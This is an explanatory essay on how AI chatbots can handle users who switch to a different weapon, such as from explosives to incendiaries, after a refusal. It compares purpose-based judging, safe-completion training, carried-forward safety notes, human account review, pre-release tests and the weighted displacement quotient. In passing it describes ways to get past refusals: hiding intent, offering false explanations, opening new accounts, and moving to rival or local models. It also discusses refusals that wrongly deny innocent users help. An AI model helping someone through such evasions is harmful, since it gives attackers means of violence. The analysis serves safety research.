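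### Judging purpose and likely harm

A rule about violence can be based on the user's stated intent instead of a list of weapons. If a chatbot refuses to help a man with explosives because he has said he wants to hurt his neighbours, it can refuse to help him with fire for the same reason.

Anthropic asks for this kind of judgement in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. Claude should consider how likely an answer is to cause harm, how severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether the information is freely available. The company suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage.

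This reasoning could preserve the gap between categories. Claude should refuse a question about making a biological weapon even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The same reasoning favours answering a neutrally worded question about fire, because the potential harm is smaller and anyone can find the information. In Anthropic's example, Claude can tell a user which household chemicals not to mix because they produce a dangerous gas, but should be more hesitant if the user asks for detailed instructions. A user who switches to a less deadly weapon and hides their purpose may therefore get more help than they got with the first.

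People also lie about their purpose. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't check what users say about themselves. It argues that someone who gives a false reason takes on part of the responsibility for the result, which may be fair to the developer but doesn't protect the victim.

OpenAI prefers to judge whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is, and it introduced training based on this approach with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in tests and that its unsafe answers were less harmful. With this approach, someone who switches to asking about a different weapon and conceals the reason should get only general guidance.

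But the training penalises only what counts as unsafe under OpenAI's policies, so the company still has to decide how much detail about incendiaries to allow. Honest professionals also lose some help. In OpenAI's pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers a calculation template without the numbers.

### Carrying a refusal forward

A question about fire is more concerning if the same person asked about bombs the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to take such history into account. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only when they are relevant to a serious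 safety concern.

The summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they could already include someone who talks about hurting people and then asks about a different weapon. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It doesn't say whether a refusal alone, without any sign of a violent purpose, would lead to a summary.

OpenAI reports that safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 16 percent within long conversations and by 52 percent across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 52 percent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 76 percent of cases, or from 20 to about 30 percent. The company ran these tests itself on deliberately difficult cases, and it doesn't say whether any simulated users changed weapons after a refusal.

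A lasting note can also carry one misunderstanding into later requests. If ChatGPT misreads a crime novelist's first question, the note could affect how it reads the next ten. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary chats, but that result is little evidence about the few people whose notes are wrong.

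In simulated conversations by Zheng and colleagues, innocent users who explained themselves after an early refusal eventually got between 37.0 and 75.2 percent of the information they needed from the 14 models. Pushing back or rewording the question achieved much less. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, supplied 52.5 percent with explanations and 15.3 percent without. If a chatbot held the early refusal against these users and became more suspicious with every related question, many would never get their answer.

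But an attacker can offer the same explanations. In conversations with explanations, the worst answer scored on average 0.6 points higher than the first on a five-point harmfulness scale for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2.4 points higher for Qwen3-Next-80B. Models evidently differ in how much they reveal while correcting a misunderstanding, so a developer would need to test both effects together.

### Monitoring the account

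Developers can also have people review accounts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company sends the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may tell the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

A reviewer who reads the whole exchange can recognise a plan that moves between weapons, even if no single question would trigger a classifier. But people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a stranger may read all of this because of one alarming question. OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police because the conversations are private.

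False suspicion does more damage here than a wrongly refused question. An innocent person could lose an account they use for work, or be questioned by the police about a short story. Because very few users are planning an attack, even an accurate system could flag more innocent people than dangerous ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its reviewers clear the people they investigate. If several people share an account, as Boko Haram's members did, refusing one person's request would also affect how the chatbot treats the others.

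Monitoring might itself cause displacement if users who learn that a company reads flagged conversations switch to a rival's chatbot or to a model on their own computer.

### Wording the refusal

The way a chatbot refuses can suggest what to ask next. For example, it might refuse to discuss one weapon but offer to discuss a related one. Even a precise explanation of what the rules forbid can show a user what they don't cover.

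OpenAI's newer training rewards models for offering safe alternatives when they refuse. In its pyrotechnics example, the alternatives would help someone running a licensed display but not an attacker. But a model trained to be helpful might offer information about a related hazard because its policy treats that subject as safe. OpenAI could check before release whether the alternatives serve the innocent purpose or supply another means of doing harm.

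Anthropic doesn't require Claude to give its reasons for declining, but Claude should make clear that it isn't helping. The company rules out secretly giving a worse answer while implying it is the best Claude can do. A refusal without reasons reveals little about the boundary, but it also gives innocent users less idea of what they need to explain.

The table compares what each design should do, if it works as intended, when a user switches from explosives to incendiaries. None of the entries is a measured result.

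| Design | User states a violent purpose | User hides the purpose | User hides it and opens a new account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen incendiaries too | Block | Block | Block | False alarms in each new category |
| Judge the user's purpose | Refusal | Probably an answer | Probably an answer | Suspicion of honest explanations |
| Judge the answer | No usable detail | No usable detail, if the policy covers it | The same | Less detail for professionals |
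| Carry the refusal forward | Refusal | Refusal more likely | No effect unless the company links the accounts | Mistakes that last |
| Reword the refusal | No hint of a substitute | No hint of a substitute | No hint of a substitute | Less guidance for innocent users |

Only wider screening works against all three users without relying on what they reveal or on a record of their earlier requests, but it is also the hardest design to extend to every hazard. It seems more practical to combine classifiers for the worst hazards, limits on detail for the others, and some memory of earlier refusals when a user has shown a violent purpose.

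### Testing before release

Before release, a developer can test how a model handles a hazard missing from its safety training. For example, the developer can train a copy without any examples about incendiaries, then ask that copy for help with them, as researchers have done with small open models. The test should include dual-use questions as well as openly violent ones, since refusals probably carry over less readily to the dual-use ones.

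A test also needs enough requests. If a model refuses 300 different requests in a row, its developer can be about 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 percent of similar ones.

A second test would change the hazard partway through a conversation. Testers would ask the same question about incendiaries at the start of a new conversation, after a refused request about explosives, and after a harmless exchange. If the model answered 30 percent of the time in the first setting, 10 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third, the refused request, and not just the length of the conversation, would be affecting its answers. If it answered 30 percent of the time in all three, the refused request would be having no effect.

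The testers would also need innocent versions, such as one in which the chatbot misunderstands a novelist's first question. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything after its first refusal. To repeat the same switch with many models and wordings, testers could use the method of Zheng and colleagues, who fixed the order of each simulated user's moves in advance, then had a language model turn each move into natural wording. In a sample of 425 turns, most human raters judged 82.1 percent to be natural.

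### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Developers have to observe real users to find out whether blocking one kind of request pushes them toward another. The clearest method is to run a new classifier on every account but have it block requests in only a randomly chosen half at first. In the other half, it would flag requests without blocking them. The developer would then compare flagged users across the two groups. If the blocked users asked about another dangerous subject, such as incendiaries, more often than the unblocked users did, the block probably caused the difference.

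This design helps show what users would have done without the refusal, which is the hardest part of a displacement claim to establish. People who had always planned to ask about both weapons should be equally common in the two groups. The groups could still influence each other if users shared information or held several accounts.

Detecting displacement requires a large but not impossible number of users. Suppose 1 percent of flagged users would ask about incendiaries anyway, and the block raises this to 2 percent. The developer would need about 2,300 flagged users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

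Leaving half of the accounts without a finished safeguard against biological weapons would be hard to defend. A company could limit the experiment to less deadly hazards, or run it while introducing the classifier gradually, if it already planned to do so. It could also block everyone and randomly vary only the wording of the refusal. This could show whether some refusals lead to more switching than others, but it couldn't measure the effect of the block itself.

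If a developer can't assign accounts at random, it can compare requests before and after the change. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends tracking the problem that the measure targets, the place or offence it might move to, and a control that the measure shouldn't affect. For an explosives classifier, these could be requests about explosives, incendiaries and credit-card fraud, respectively.

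The Center has three criteria for choosing where to look for displacement. There should be a logical reason to expect it there, so incendiaries are a better choice than fraud. The category should be similar in size to the screened one, because twenty extra requests would not be noticeable among a hundred thousand about violence in general. And nothing else, such as new rules on incendiaries or better detection, should be changing the category at the same time.

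### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a single number for comparing displacement with a measure's success. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets out the calculation and says it can be used for any form of displacement if the comparison groups meet the three criteria. With S for requests in the screened category, A for the adjacent category and C for the control, the weighted displacement quotient is:

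WDQ = (A(after) ÷ C(after) − A(before) ÷ C(before)) ÷ (S(after) ÷ C(after) − S(before) ÷ C(before))

The numerator measures how much the adjacent category changed relative to the control, and the denominator does the same for the screened category. The following example is invented.

| Requests per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives (screened) | 400 | 200 |
| Incendiaries (adjacent) | 100 | 120 |
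| Credit-card fraud (control) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

WDQ = (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.1

A tenth of the reduction has reappeared as requests about incendiaries. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a result between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled only part of the gain, and a result below −1 means that it outweighed the gain. A positive result indicates diffusion of benefits. By the Center's formula, the total net effect in this example is 180 fewer requests.

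The control can change the conclusion. Suppose the chatbot gained users and requests about fraud, the control, rose from 1,000 to 1,200. Requests about incendiaries would have grown at the same rate, so the quotient would be 0. The extra 20 requests about incendiaries would reflect the chatbot's growth rather than displacement.

Monthly counts of about 100 often vary by 10 or more by chance. Even if every request were independent, a rise from 100 to 120 would be consistent with a true change anywhere from a small fall to a rise of almost 50, so the quotient could lie anywhere between about +0.05 and −0.25. Real counts vary even more, because one persistent person can send twenty requests. Counting people would be safer than counting requests, and several months of data would be better than one.

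The quotient can also mislead when the safeguard doesn't reduce requests. If refused users kept rewording their questions, requests about explosives might rise from 400 to 450. If requests about incendiaries still rose from 100 to 120, the quotient would be +0.4, which looks like diffusion even though requests rose in both categories. A developer should first check that requests in the screened category fell relative to the control.

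Requests and misuse can change separately, because a classifier can stop harmful answers from the first day while people go on asking. The developer should therefore run the calculation twice, once for the people who asked and once for the harmful answers they received. The first would show whether users switched, and the second whether switching got them any help.

Finally, the quotient gives every request the same weight. In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) corrects for this in a related measure by estimating the change in each type of crime separately, weighting it by that crime's harm and adding the results. The choice of weights could easily matter more than the counts. In the example, if an answered request about incendiaries did five times as much expected harm as one about explosives, the 20 extra requests would cancel half of the benefit. At ten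 times the harm, they would cancel all of it, in line with the break-even calculation.

### People who leave for another model

In the example, 200 requests about explosives disappeared and 20 reappeared as requests about incendiaries. The quotient counts the other 180 as prevented. If 60 of them went to another company's chatbot, 40 percent of the reduction would have moved elsewhere instead of 10 percent, but the first company's records would look the same.

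Developers could look for displacement between companies without identifying anyone. Each would have to share monthly counts of people and harmful answers in each hazard category, using common definitions, as well as the dates of its safeguard changes and the error rates of its detectors. After one company changed its safeguards, researchers could treat explosives requests at a rival as the adjacent category and check whether they rose. But if the rival already received 5,000 such requests a month, an extra 60 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The method would work only for large shifts or for several safeguard changes analyzed together.

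Tracing individuals would be more sensitive. Companies could convert email addresses or phone numbers into codes and have an independent body match them. This would show whether a person refused by one chatbot on Monday asked another about incendiaries on Tuesday. It would also create a list of people several companies considered suspicious, most of them probably innocent, and it would miss anyone who used a different address or number.

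No arrangement between companies would cover open models that people run on their own computers. Researchers could look for signs of displacement to these models only afterwards, in police records and seized devices, or by asking people what they did when a chatbot refused them.
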